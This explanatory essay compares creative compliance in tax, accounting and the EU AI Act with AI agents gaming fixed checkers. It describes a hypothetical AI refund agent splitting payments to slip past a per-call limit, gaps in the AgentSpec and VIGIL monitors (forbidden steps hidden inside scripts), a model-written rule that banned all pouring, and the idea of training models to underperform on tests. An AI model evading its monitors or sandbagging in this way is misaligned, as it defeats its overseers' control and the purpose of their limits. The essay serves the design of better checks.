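# How rule writers and AI agents adapt to a fixed checker over time

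## What is a fixed checker, and who adapts to it?

A fixed checker is a procedure that decides whether someone has obeyed a rule and stays the same while the rules and the behavior they govern change. It may be a court's settled method of reading statutes, a yearly audit, the test suite that a program must pass, or software that approves or blocks an AI system's actions. Every checker misses some things. When it stays the same for a long time, both those who must satisfy it and those who write the rules learn what it misses.

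The pattern appears in largely unrelated fields. The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls it creative compliance when people follow the letter of a rule while defeating the policy behind it. Computer scientists call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an AI system satisfies its stated objective without achieving the intended result.

Each case has three roles. The rule writer states what is required, and may be a legislature, a regulator, a software developer, or an AI system asked to draft the specification. The agent must satisfy the rule and benefits from doing so with less effort or expense. Agents include taxpayers, firms, and AI systems that act through tools, for instance by sending email or paying out money. The checker is the procedure that decides whether the agent met the rule. A person may carry it out, but replacing one judge with another who applies the same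 method does not change the checker.

### A refund limit

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle complaints, under the rule that it may refund up to $500 without approval. The rule is meant to make sure a human looks at any large payout. Each time the agent calls the refund tool, a program called the checker compares only the amount in that call with 500. This check is narrower than both the rule's wording and its purpose.

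A customer wants $600 back for a broken appliance. The agent makes two refunds of $300. Both calls pass the checker, so the shop refunds $600 without a human reviewing it.

The agent may not have broken the rule as worded, since "up to $500" could mean per refund or per complaint. In practice the limit is per refund, because the checker applies the limit to each refund separately. But the rule's purpose was defeated, and it will be defeated again whenever an agent splits a payment. A blind spot is a kind of conduct that defeats the rule's purpose but that the checker accepts. Two refunds of $300 can also be legitimate, for example if the customer returned two unrelated items on the same day. The two calls look the same in both cases, so a program that examines each call separately cannot tell the cases apart.

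A checker can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing what should fail, as with the split refund. False rejection is failing what should pass. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker much like the shop's, and its documentation contains a small example of false rejection. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts an AI agent's requests and evaluates each one before the agent can use a tool. *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's guide to the language in which customers write their limits, uses a refund tool as its sample case. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the sample policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement and fails the check.

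Suppose the shop's rule writer notices the split refunds. The obvious fix is to require approval before any customer receives more than $500 in total. That rule is closer to the purpose of the limit, but the checker can't enforce it because it doesn't keep a running total. The writer can only reword the limit in terms that the checker can evaluate from the contents of a single call.

Lowering the cap is one such rewording. To pay out $600, the agent needs three refunds under a $250 cap and six under a $100 cap. A cap of *c* dollars per call allows *n* × *c* dollars over *n* calls, so no cap above zero limits the total. Each lower cap also falsely rejects more legitimate refunds and sends them to a human. At $100, a customer with a good claim to $400 has to wait. The writer can make the blind spot more tedious to exploit, but can remove it only by requiring approval for every refund.

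AWS offers to turn a plain-English limit into a formal policy, but the translation depends on the gateway's schema, which describes the available tools. Spending limits on AI agents show the same mismatch between what a rule writer wants to limit and what the checker counts. According to *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, the toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen cap the number of calls. An operator who wants to cap dollars instead must add a separate layer that tracks cost. Some other tools track dollars, but only after each call, so a single call can still push spending over the limit.

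### Checking one action or the whole run

Would a better checker solve the shop's problem? Two research systems give some idea.

The first, AgentSpec, is a small language for writing limits on AI agents. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a transfer of money, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement pauses the agent until the user confirms. The software intervenes after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. A rule can also check the amount, so the shop could write its $500 limit in a few lines.

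For a trigger of this kind, the check needs only the current state and the proposed action. The formal definition also gives it the history of the run, so a programmer could presumably write a custom condition that adds up earlier refunds. The paper on the second system, however, treats AgentSpec as a checker of one pending action at a time, which cannot access evidence elsewhere in the run.

The second system, *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps an ordered record of every tool call the agent has made, including the arguments, the output and whether the call succeeded. It checks each new action against the whole record before the action goes ahead. A rule can therefore require one step to come before another, forbid a step until some other step has intervened, or require two steps to involve the same object.

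VIGIL's main example is a driving system that picks out moving objects in dashcam video. The agent estimates the camera's own motion, uses the estimate to produce the final image mask, and then runs a format check on the mask. Each call is valid on its own, and the mask passes. But the policy requires the agent to validate the motion estimate before any later step uses it, and no step did. Inspecting a single call can't reveal this fault, because the fault is a missing earlier call. In VIGIL's terms, for every step that consumes an object *x*, some earlier step must have validated the same *x*.

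VIGIL could enforce a rule that blocks a second refund until a human approves it. This would stop the second of the two $300 payments, but it would also stop the second of two honest $100 payments, which together are well under the limit. The shop needs a rule about the total refunded, and VIGIL's policy language cannot add. Its conditions match text, compare values and order events. The rule writer therefore has more options than before, but is still limited to rules the checker can evaluate.

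Li and colleagues compared four checkers on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a policy. One of the checkers, Progent, turns a policy into a list of permitted calls. Another was an AI judge that read the whole run and gave a verdict.

| Checker | False acceptances (of 72) | False rejections (of 80) | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 3 | 8 | 7% |
| AI judge | 24 | 5 | 20% |
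| AgentSpec | 38 | 12 | 34% |
| Progent | 32 | 47 | 52% |

Tossing a coin would average 50%, so Progent was of no use on these runs. The average weights both errors equally, which suits a comparison but may not suit a shop, where a missed payout and a delayed refund cost different people different amounts.

The gap between VIGIL and AgentSpec is also largely due to the choice of runs. Li and colleagues built this set around violations that depend on order and history, which VIGIL is designed to catch. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, a single action usually reveals the violation. VIGIL caught 298 violating runs there and AgentSpec caught 290, so checking the whole run is worthwhile only when the harm comes from a combination of steps.

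It also has blind spots. In one of the runs VIGIL missed, the agent called a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check that the policy required between the two steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the record. An agent with something to gain could put other forbidden sequences in scripts.

Some errors start with the rule writer. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write AgentSpec rules from a description of the risks and some examples. Its rules stopped about 87% of the risky code in cases it had not seen. Where they failed, a rule to protect sensitive files might cover only the files named in the examples. For a household robot told not to pour liquids where they would do damage, o1 banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

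### Rules, standards and timing

Both systems need precise conditions before they can judge an action. The shop could instead tell its agent to refund whatever is reasonable, and look into doubtful cases later. Lawyers call the first kind of requirement a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defined the difference by timing rather than precision. A rule gets its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone has done.

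Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) restates that how detailed a law is and whether it is a rule are separate questions. A schedule of 40 refund limits that vary by product and customer history is complicated but still a rule. The $500 limit is a simple rule known as a bright line, a test fixed in advance that leaves no room for judgement.

Kaplow mainly compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use because the person deciding how to act must predict what an adjudicator will say, and the adjudicator must then work out what the standard requires. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. But an agent that knows exactly where the line is can plan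 around it as well as keep to it.

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, applies the distinction between rules and standards to AI. Nay argues that nobody can write if-then rules in advance for every situation an AI system will meet, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency, but that people can adapt a standard to new circumstances. Legislators sometimes use both rules and standards. A tax code may set a percentage threshold and add an anti-abuse rule. Despite its name, an anti-abuse rule is a standard, because it lets the tax authority override literal compliance when a transaction defeats the law's purpose.

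A checker that applies a standard can still be fixed. Suppose the shop asks an AI judge whether each refund was reasonable, and always uses the same model with the same instructions. The requirement is open-ended, but the procedure for applying it never changes, so an agent that deals with the judge daily may learn what it lets through.

### What stays fixed

"Fixed" can refer to the text of the rule or to the procedure that checks it, and either can change without the other. The shop could leave its $500 rule untouched for ten years but install software that adds up each customer's refunds, and splitting refunds would stop working. Or it could rewrite its refund policy every month but keep a program that compares one amount with one number, and the program would still miss split refunds.

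A fixed procedure can also be secret. A tax office might choose returns for audit by the same undisclosed formula every year. AI developers do something similar with a held-out check, a second check that the agent neither sees nor is trained on. An agent that learns the verdicts may still work out a secret procedure. If refunds of $450 and $499 go through and one of $500 does not, the agent can make a fair guess at the threshold. The rule writer may know a procedure that the agent does not, or the reverse.

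A fixed enforcement contract is a standing commitment by whoever controls the checker not to change it, even if the rules and agents change. Without one, a checker may stay the same only because nobody has got round to changing it. Software engineers use "contract" in a different sense. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), for example, proposes contracts that set out conditions an AI agent must meet and how it should recover when it fails to meet them. These contracts bind the agent, so an operator could adopt one and still replace the monitoring software.

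The commitment matters because learning takes effort, and that effort is more worthwhile when its results last. If the shop promises never to change its program, an agent that has learned how to split refunds can keep doing so indefinitely. The rule writer also gains lasting knowledge of which wordings the program will enforce and how many honest customers each one will delay. Which side gains more from a fixed checker?

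## How do people obey a rule and defeat its purpose?

People have long studied the checkers in tax and company law, and many lawyers and accountants make a living from what they have found. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, distinguishes four responses to a law that costs people money. In committed compliance, they obey willingly. In capitulative compliance, they complain but pay. In non-compliance, they break the law, for example by inventing expenses or taking undeclared cash abroad. In creative compliance, those who can afford the advice have lawyers rearrange their affairs so that an expensive rule no longer covers them, or a favorable one now does.

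McBarnet wrote the paper for a research center that the Australian Taxation Office had set up with a university. The tax office's policy was to try persuasion first and penalize only people who still refused to comply. Creative compliance undermines that policy because the taxpayer already claims to be complying, and the tax office must defeat the claim before it can penalize anyone. Often nobody contests the claim, so it stands.

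Taxpayers also risk little if a scheme fails in court. They have to pay the tax but usually escape the penalties and disgrace of fraud, and McBarnet has called this function of such schemes "fraud insurance". Suppose a scheme costs £100,000 in fees and would save £1 million in tax. If failure means only paying the tax that was due anyway, the scheme is worth trying unless the chance of failure is above 90%. Some schemes shade into fraud. McBarnet quotes the head of the Australian tax office, who thought competition among promoters had pushed a few of them that far.

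### Gaps, exemptions and definitions

Creative compliance relies on a gap, an exemption, or a precise definition or threshold in the law. A gap lets an adviser ask "where does it say I can't do that?", and a business can reorganize itself to fit an exemption. McBarnet argues that avoiders do particularly well under precise law, though regulators often blame avoidance on vague law. When a definition lists what counts, avoiders can use the list to design something it doesn't cover.

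One of her examples concerns value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that the UK decided to extend to domestic fuel. Some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel and, as a business, could reclaim the VAT it paid. It then sold hot water to the residence. Water carried no VAT, so nobody bore the tax.

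McBarnet argues that people can obey a rule and defeat its purpose partly because its wording allows it and partly because of their attitude to law. They treat law as "a material to be worked on" rather than as a legitimate policy to carry out. Reading the same definition, one finance director may ask what the company has to disclose, while another asks what kind of company would fall outside it.

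McBarnet's evidence comes from in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people in the UK and Australia, together with statutes, court cases and the schemes themselves. This is good evidence of how a scheme works and what its designers were responding to, but not of how common such schemes are. She calls creative compliance "pervasive" and says that household-name companies used it routinely, but she gives no counts, and interviews with specialists in avoidance would make it look common whether or not it was. The attitude that law is raw material is also hard to measure separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain, since the clearest sign that a company holds it is that the company has built a scheme.

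The interviews show that agents sometimes learn what a checker will accept by asking. Officials and accountants told McBarnet that the Inland Revenue, then the UK's tax authority, often received requests for informal advice on "no-names" transactions, in which an adviser describes a deal without identifying the client. Officials were reluctant to give rulings on this basis, but they valued the requests as a way to learn about the latest schemes. If the authority leaves a practice alone, advisers may also treat that as approval and build on it.

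### Paying bankers in wine

National insurance is a UK charge on pay, and both employers and employees contribute. Shares were once exempt, so financial firms paid part of their employees' salaries as large bonuses in shares, which staff could sell at once. The government then extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Employers switched to fine wine, which staff could sell just as quickly but which wasn't traded on a recognised exchange.

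The new rule was much wider than a ban on the share trick, so its writers had clearly tried to think ahead, but they picked the wrong feature. Employers needed something that staff could sell easily, and trading on an exchange is only one sign of that. The rule described the last scheme in general terms, so the next one only had to use something easy to sell that wasn't traded on an exchange.

### The orphan subsidiary

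McBarnet's fullest case, from research with Christopher Whelan, concerns company accounts. It begins, oddly, with directors who got into trouble for disclosing too much.

A parent company has to publish accounts that include the profits, losses, assets and debts of its subsidiaries, to give a full picture of everything it controls. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors charged directors with including in their group's accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired. The directors argued that they effectively controlled the company, that it was in substance a subsidiary, and that the accounts were true and fair only if they included it. The prosecution succeeded, and the Department of Trade then issued a statement stressing that companies had to follow the law's definitions strictly.

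This was only a magistrates' court case, but firms drew a lesson from it. If real control was not enough to put a company into the group accounts, then a company that a parent really controlled could also stay out of them, provided it missed the definition. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if either of two things was true:

- A owned more than half of B's equity capital.
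- A controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

Advisers designed companies that met neither test for a subsidiary. In one of the simplest versions, company B issued ordinary and preference shares in equal amounts. Company A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares, so A owned exactly half of the capital and no more. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the board's composition. But each of A's directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one. On a board of six, A's three directors had six votes and the bank's three had three, so A could win every board vote even though B was not legally its subsidiary.

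This was the "orphan subsidiary", which firms used widely in the 1980s to make their accounts look better. Suppose a group with £50 million of debt wants to borrow another £150 million for a takeover. Its group accounts will show £200 million of debt if it borrows through an ordinary subsidiary, but only £50 million if it borrows through an orphan. These figures affect share prices, managers' bonuses and how much more the group can borrow. Directors who were challenged could cite Argyll and say they had no choice, because the law required them to leave out any company that did not meet the definition.

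Parliament replaced the definition through the Companies Act 1989. Broadly, a parent now had to include any entity in which it had a participating interest and over which it exercised control in practice. Legislators refused to define these terms further, and said openly that they did not want to give avoiders more detail to exploit.

Some companies looked for exemptions from the new definition. Others set up what McBarnet calls the deadlocked joint venture. Two companies each took half of a new business and claimed that neither actually exercised control, so the business appeared in neither company's accounts.

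The claim might be true. Some equal partnerships have no controlling partner, just as some pairs of $300 refunds are honest, and the formal structure looks the same either way. The new definition may also have made avoidance less attractive. The parent kept two-thirds of the votes in an orphan subsidiary, but in a deadlocked venture it had to share power equally, at least on paper, with another company that had its own interests. McBarnet does not report how many firms made the switch, so her case shows that firms could get around the broader wording, but not how much avoidance remained. Other broad principles in tax and accounting met similar resistance.

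### Who decides what the purpose is?

All of these stories assume that the law had a purpose and that the people avoiding it knew what it was. Picciotto (2007), in *Constructing Compliance*, questions that assumption and names McBarnet's distinction between letter and spirit as an example of it. Picciotto argues that a rule's meaning continues to develop after the legislature passes it, as taxpayers, advisers and officials interpret it, argue about it and respond to one another. Those dealings partly determine what counts as compliance. For example, Picciotto expects that taxpayers would give very different accounts of the rule on which expenses employees may deduct from taxable income. Some would sincerely think they were complying while the tax office saw them as avoiders.

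The argument draws on an old dispute between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. Fuller replied that even in a clear case, nobody can apply a rule without some view of what it is for. If Fuller was right, people who disagree about a rule's purpose may also disagree, in good faith, about how it applies in the clearest cases.

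Picciotto (2004), in a draft also titled *Constructing Compliance*, illustrates this with the Vestey family, whose food business imported eggs from China and beef from Argentina. Britain taxed companies run from Britain on their worldwide profits, while a Chicago rival sold a great deal of meat in Britain and paid almost no British tax. The Vestey brothers moved their headquarters to Argentina in 1915. William Vestey later told a royal commission that when a business kills an animal and sells the products in 50 countries, nobody can say how much of the profit belongs to each country. He said he would gladly pay a tax on turnover if his foreign competitors paid it too.

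The government gave the brothers no assurance, so they took legal advice and set up a family trust in Paris. They came back to London and leased their overseas properties to a British company, which paid its rent to the trust. The income was for their relatives, but the brothers kept the right to direct how the trustees invested the fund.

In 1936 and 1938 Parliament passed laws to tax UK residents who moved assets abroad but kept the "power to enjoy" the income. The Revenue claimed £4 million from the brothers for the years 1937 to 1941. It won in the lower courts, but in 1949 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the family. The judges held that a right to direct investments was not a power to enjoy income. They added that the brothers held the right jointly, while the statute referred to the power of "a person", in the singular.

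Picciotto accepts that the Vesteys were avoiding tax. But they thought their conduct was legitimate, the judges found it lawful, and decades of such disputes helped produce today's international tax rules. Picciotto thinks it is misleading to call this a game, because players of a game normally agree on what its rules mean.

The example is more convincing for the years before 1936 than for those after. When the brothers set up their trust, countries had not agreed on how to divide the taxation of a business that operated in many of them, so it was hard to say what a fair British tax on the Vesteys would have been. By 1938 Parliament had made its aim reasonably plain, though the family could still think it unfair. An argument about whether "a person" includes two brothers concerns the wording of the law rather than that aim.

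McBarnet wrote before this criticism, but she already accepts that law is open to interpretation and that nobody can say whether a scheme is legal until a court has decided. Judging from her paper, she would probably reply that avoiders create many of the gray areas themselves. For example, avoiders who give half of a board double votes do so deliberately, not because they misunderstand what a subsidiary is. She also concedes that treating the policy behind a law as the measure of compliance is "problematic in many ways".

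Both accounts can be right about different cases. It helps to ask whether anyone would have chosen the arrangement without the rule. Hardly any bank would pay its staff in wine, or sell its boiler and buy back the hot water, except to escape a charge, so these arrangements fairly clearly follow the letter of the rule but not its spirit. An employee who deducts the cost of a suit, however, may have bought it for work without thinking about tax, and Picciotto's description fits that case better.

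The disagreement matters because the idea of a blind spot assumes that the rule has a purpose to defeat. The shop owner in the refund example can say what the $500 limit is for, but a legislature that settled on a law's wording through lobbying and compromise may have had no single purpose.

### The same moves under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It places the heaviest duties on uses and models that it classes as risky. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the Act for weaknesses, as a security tester searches software. They looked for conduct that would comply with the letter of the Act but go against its intent, and would save an AI company money. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion.

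Companies have reason to try it. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that making a single system comply with the Act could cost as much as €400,000. But open defiance is unattractive because the fine for a serious breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The strategies they describe use much the same materials as McBarnet's. They group these strategies by whether a company escapes the Act entirely, fits itself into an exemption, or moves into a category with lighter duties.

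A company could try to escape the rules entirely by keeping its product outside the definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy. It could have a person make the final decision, then argue that the software only gives advice. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk to the public might be no lower. The company could also pass the AI's output through ordinary rule-based software and present the product as a traditional program.

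The exemptions cover AI developed solely for scientific research and, with exceptions, systems released under free and open-source licenses. A company could classify commercial work as research and later use the results in its products. It could also claim the open-source exemption by publishing a model that costs too much for most others to run. The research exemption has a well-known precedent in whaling, where Japan killed about 330 whales a year in the name of science.

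Legal categories give companies the most precise targets for avoiding obligations. A general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer could stay below that threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A company that sells AI systems could also describe their intended purpose very narrowly. If a customer then changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the customer becomes the legal "provider" and takes on most of the obligations.

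One of the strategies that Yew and colleagues propose doesn't fit the scheme well. They suggest that developers might train a model to underperform on official tests, and compare this to the software that Volkswagen used to lower its cars' emissions during testing. But Volkswagen broke the law, so it is a poor example of following the letter of the law.

These are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues say that few real cases had been documented when they wrote, and they rely largely on parallels from other fields. No court had yet interpreted the Act, and judges may reject some of the readings the strategies depend on.

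The European Union has since amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as education from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies therefore have more time to study these rules before anyone enforces them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gained time for itself. However, Raposo objects that the Act demands too much, not that companies can avoid it.

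The delay is partly because technical standards are late. Yew and colleagues had hoped standards would close some loopholes, for example by specifying what a company must publish to count as open-source. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk AI had appeared.

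Some of the amendments do make avoidance harder. The AI Office, the EU's central supervisor, now has authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group developed the model and the system, not only when one company developed both. Otherwise, a group could have kept a system outside the office's authority by putting it in a different subsidiary from the model. The stated reason for the change was coherent supervision, but the amended rule also disregards the corporate structure, which the British definition of 1985 failed to do.

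AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products counts as high-risk. Under the new definition, whether a component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify. Providers could exploit this by relabeling their software, but the amendment adds an override. A lift manufacturer's door-control software, for example, is still a safety component if a malfunction would endanger passengers, even if the manufacturer calls it a convenience feature.

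A company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For systems sold to other customers, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off significant redesigns, even ones that would make the product safer.

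The amendment also requires an original provider to share documentation and known faults with a customer who turns its product into a high-risk system, and adds fines for providers that don't. But the duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make that change, so providers still benefit from describing a product's purpose narrowly.

The European Union did not change its definition of an AI system, its research and open-source exemptions, or its computing threshold. Because the threshold is still 10²⁵ operations, a developer can still calculate in advance how much training will keep a new model under it.

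## Why do bright lines in tax law invite avoidance?

A developer who calculates how much training will keep a model under 10²⁵ operations is doing what taxpayers have done for generations. Tax authorities apply the same tests to millions of people, so they favor tests that need no judgment. In the United States, a couple's marital status on the last day of the year counts for the whole year, and some couples would pay less tax if they were single. *The Common Knowledge of Tax Abuse* (Gergen 2001) describes couples who divorced at the end of December and remarried in January. The courts refused to treat them as single. But Gergen thinks that a couple who foolishly divorced after a holiday quarrel and remarried in the new year should count as divorced, even though they signed the same papers on the same dates.

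A couple who know the date know exactly what to change and when. Few people are likely to bother, because even a temporary divorce is a lot of trouble. Other tax rules depend on things that are much easier to change, such as who owns an asset or how many shares someone holds.

### How a rare transaction becomes common

In *Formalism in the Tax Law*, Weisbach (1999) explains why bright-line rules tend to need repair. The argument starts with a rule writer who has settled how to tax ordinary transactions and must decide what to do about unusual ones. Covering an unusual transaction takes work, because officials must draft the provision and advisers must read it to find out whether it applies to their clients. If the transaction is very rare, it seems sensible to leave it out and accept that the rule will occasionally produce the wrong tax.

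A standard can leave rare transactions unaddressed, because an adjudicator can decide how to tax one when it comes up. A rule settles the treatment in advance, so anyone who carries out a rare transaction that the rule didn't account for gets the wrong tax, which may be far too low. The transaction had been rare only because nobody had a tax reason to do it. Once advisers notice the low tax, they recommend the transaction to clients who would never have thought of it.

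Some made-up figures show how much this can matter. Suppose taxpayers carry out a million transactions a year, and each should bear $10,000 in tax, or $10 billion in total. A gap in the rule lets 0.1% of them escape, so the government loses 1,000 × $10,000, or $10 million. Closing the gap would add $50 to the cost of advice on each transaction, or $50 million overall, so the rule writer reasonably leaves it open. Taxpayers then arrange their transactions so that 20% fall into the gap. The loss rises to 200,000 × $10,000, or $2 billion, which is far more than the cost of closing the gap.

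The rule writer had counted the odd transactions correctly but mistakenly treated their number as fixed, when it depended on the rule. To avoid this mistake, a rule writer has to cover every transaction that would become popular if the rule taxed it too lightly, including some that nobody has yet carried out. Weisbach concludes that tax rules must cover more cases than standards and so become more complex.

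Weisbach claims that a simple tax rule is hard to keep simple because people rearrange their affairs around it. He disagrees with Kaplow, who held complexity constant when comparing the costs of rules and standards.

The argument depends on taxpayers learning about the gap and being able to use it cheaply. If using it costs more than $10,000 in fees and inconvenience, the transaction stays rare. The argument also assumes that an adjudicator can tax the unusual case correctly afterwards. Weisbach favored backing simple rules with anti-abuse standards. Levmore's reply explored hiding the law's content from people until they had acted.

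### Swapping property through a partnership

One of Weisbach's cases is an exchange that tax lawyers call a mixing bowl. Suppose Ann owns a building worth $10 million that cost her $1 million, and Ben owns a patent worth the same amount. Each wants what the other has. If they swap, Ann owes tax on a gain of $9 million.

US law generally doesn't tax people for putting property into a partnership or for taking property out of one. This makes sense for ordinary businesses, whose partners have pooled their assets without cashing in. But it gives Ann and Ben another way to trade:

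1. Ann puts the building into a new partnership, and Ben puts in the patent.
2. The partnership later gives the building to Ben and the patent to Ann.

Neither step is taxable, yet the two owners have swapped their property. Ann's original cost of $1 million carries over to the patent, so she would owe the tax if she sold it. But she may not sell it for decades, and if she keeps it until she dies, her heirs can escape income tax on the gain altogether.

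Congress responded by treating some of these transfers as disguised sales. The regulations presume that transfers more than two years apart are not a sale, and taxpayers needn't report them. As Gergen points out, someone determined to avoid the tax will accept the cost and inconvenience of remaining in a partnership with the buyer for two years. In 1989 Congress added a rule taxing the person who contributed the property if the partnership passed it to another partner within five years. Congress extended that period to seven years in 1997.

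Each extension makes the scheme less attractive, since Ann and Ben have to stay in business together longer. But it also catches partners who pooled their property without thinking about tax and fell out in the sixth year. Lowering the shop's refund cap had the same two effects.

### A tax loss without a real one

Weisbach also discusses a currency straddle, a pair of opposite bets on a currency in which one side gains whatever the other loses. In a simplified version, an American company forms a partnership with a foreign investor who pays no US tax and takes an 80% share. The partnership makes both bets, and the exchange rate moves until one is $50 million ahead and the other $50 million behind.

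The partnership closes the winning bet first. Of the $50 million gain, $40 million goes to the foreign investor, which owes no tax on it, and $10 million goes to the American company. The investor then sells its share to another company in the American group, at a price that reflects the loss on the remaining bet. Finally, the partnership closes the losing bet, and the whole $50 million loss goes to the American group. After subtracting its $10 million gain, the group has a tax loss of $40 million, although the two bets together broke even.

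At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, a loss of that size could save $14 million. The group would have a matching gain if it later wound up the partnership, but it could put that off for years.

The scheme works because the partnership doesn't have to adjust its tax records when a new partner buys in. If it did, the second American company could not claim a loss already reflected in the purchase price. Making the adjustment optional spares ordinary partnerships a lot of bookkeeping. Gergen describes a real case, *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner*, in which a taxpayer combined an optional partnership adjustment with a technical rule about debts with uncertain payments to produce an artificial loss. In 2004 Congress made the adjustment compulsory when a new partner buys into a partnership with a built-in loss of more than $250,000, so small partnerships still avoid the paperwork.

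### Following one threshold: companies that move abroad

The rules on corporate inversions have a longer history of repairs. In an inversion, a US company becomes foreign for tax purposes while its shareholders keep control. Before the tax reform of 2017, the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits, though they could usually postpone tax on foreign profits until they brought them home. It taxed foreign companies only on what they earned in the United States. Inversions used to be simple, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017). A US company set up a foreign subsidiary and arranged for the subsidiary to acquire it, and the company's operations hardly changed.

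In 2004 Congress added section 7874 to the tax code. Under it, the tax treatment depends on how much of the new foreign parent the old company's shareholders own. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff advise Congress, calls the intermediate penalty a "toll charge".

| Former US shareholders' stake | Tax treatment |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | The new parent counts as a US company, so the move saves no tax |
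| At least 60% but less than 80% | The parent counts as foreign, but the company generally can't use past losses or foreign tax credits to reduce tax on gains from the move |
| Less than 60% | The law doesn't treat the deal as an inversion |

Companies could no longer invert by merging with their own subsidiaries, but they could still move to a country where they already did substantial business. Regulations at one point set the requirement at 10% of the company's activity, and several companies used this route. In 2012 the Treasury raised the requirement to 25%, which effectively closed that route, according to Marples and Gravelle (2021) in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*.

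The other route was to merge with a foreign company of the right size. If a US company worth *U* merges with a foreign company worth *F* and all shareholders take shares in the new parent, the former US shareholders own *U* / (*U* + *F*) of it. A US company worth $90 billion therefore needs a partner worth more than $22.5 billion to bring that share below 80%, and more than $60 billion to bring it below 60%.

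Companies had good reason to look for a workaround. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that worldwide tax fell from 29% of earnings to 18% on average among profitable companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014, though some ended up with a higher ratio. The companies that announced inversions in 2014 had combined assets of $319 billion, more than those of all the companies that had inverted in the previous 30 years.

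A company could also change the ratio without finding a bigger partner. It could pay its shareholders a large dividend before the merger to shrink the US side, or choose a partner that held a lot of cash and other passive assets. Some companies moved only part of their business, because section 7874 applied when the foreign company acquired "substantially all" of the US company's property. In September 2014 the Treasury announced rules against these techniques and made it harder for inverted companies to use their untaxed foreign profits. The drug company AbbVie and the fruit company Chiquita canceled their mergers, but Burger King went ahead with its move to Canada.

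The Treasury added restrictions in November 2015. Inversions slowed, but Marples and Gravelle report that in many of the remaining deals the companies had arranged for the U.S. company's shareholders to own less than 60% of the new parent. The largest was the $160 billion merger that Pfizer and Allergan, an Irish company, announced that same month. Pfizer's shareholders were to own about 56%.

Allergan was big enough for this partly because it had recently taken over large American drug companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Issues Inversion Regulations and Proposed Earnings Stripping Regulations* (2016) explains how such takeovers weaken the test. Suppose a foreign company worth $30 billion issues shares to buy an American one worth $40 billion. The American company's shareholders get 40/70 of the combined company, or 57%, so the deal passes. The enlarged company, worth $70 billion, can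 then merge with an American company worth $100 billion. That deal passes too, because the second company's shareholders would own 100/170, or 59%. Had the foreign company still been worth $30 billion, their stake would have been 100/130, or 77%.

On April 4, 2016, the Treasury told companies to exclude from the calculation any shares that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. In the example, this brings the stake back to 77%. Pfizer and Allergan abandoned their merger two days later.

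The Treasury also proposed rules to reduce the tax savings from inversions. After moving abroad, a group could have its American subsidiary issue debt to the new foreign parent and deduct the interest from its American profits, without investing the loan in anything. The proposed rules would treat much of this debt as shares, and payments on shares aren't deductible. A company that gains less from crossing a line has less reason to look for a way across, wherever the line is.

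The Treasury also gave companies no grace period to finish their deals, even those already signed. The accounting firm EY (2016) noted that the 2014 and 2015 rules applied to acquisitions completed on or after the day the Treasury announced them, and that most of the new rules applied from April 4, 2016.

The data fit the view that the repairs worked, though they can't show how much each one contributed. Foreign acquisitions of US businesses fell by 15% in 2016 and 32% in 2017. Those from Ireland, a favorite destination, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. These figures include ordinary takeovers, and a few huge deals can dominate a year. Congress didn't cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% until December 2017, so the cut can't have caused the fall directly, although some companies may have been waiting for it.

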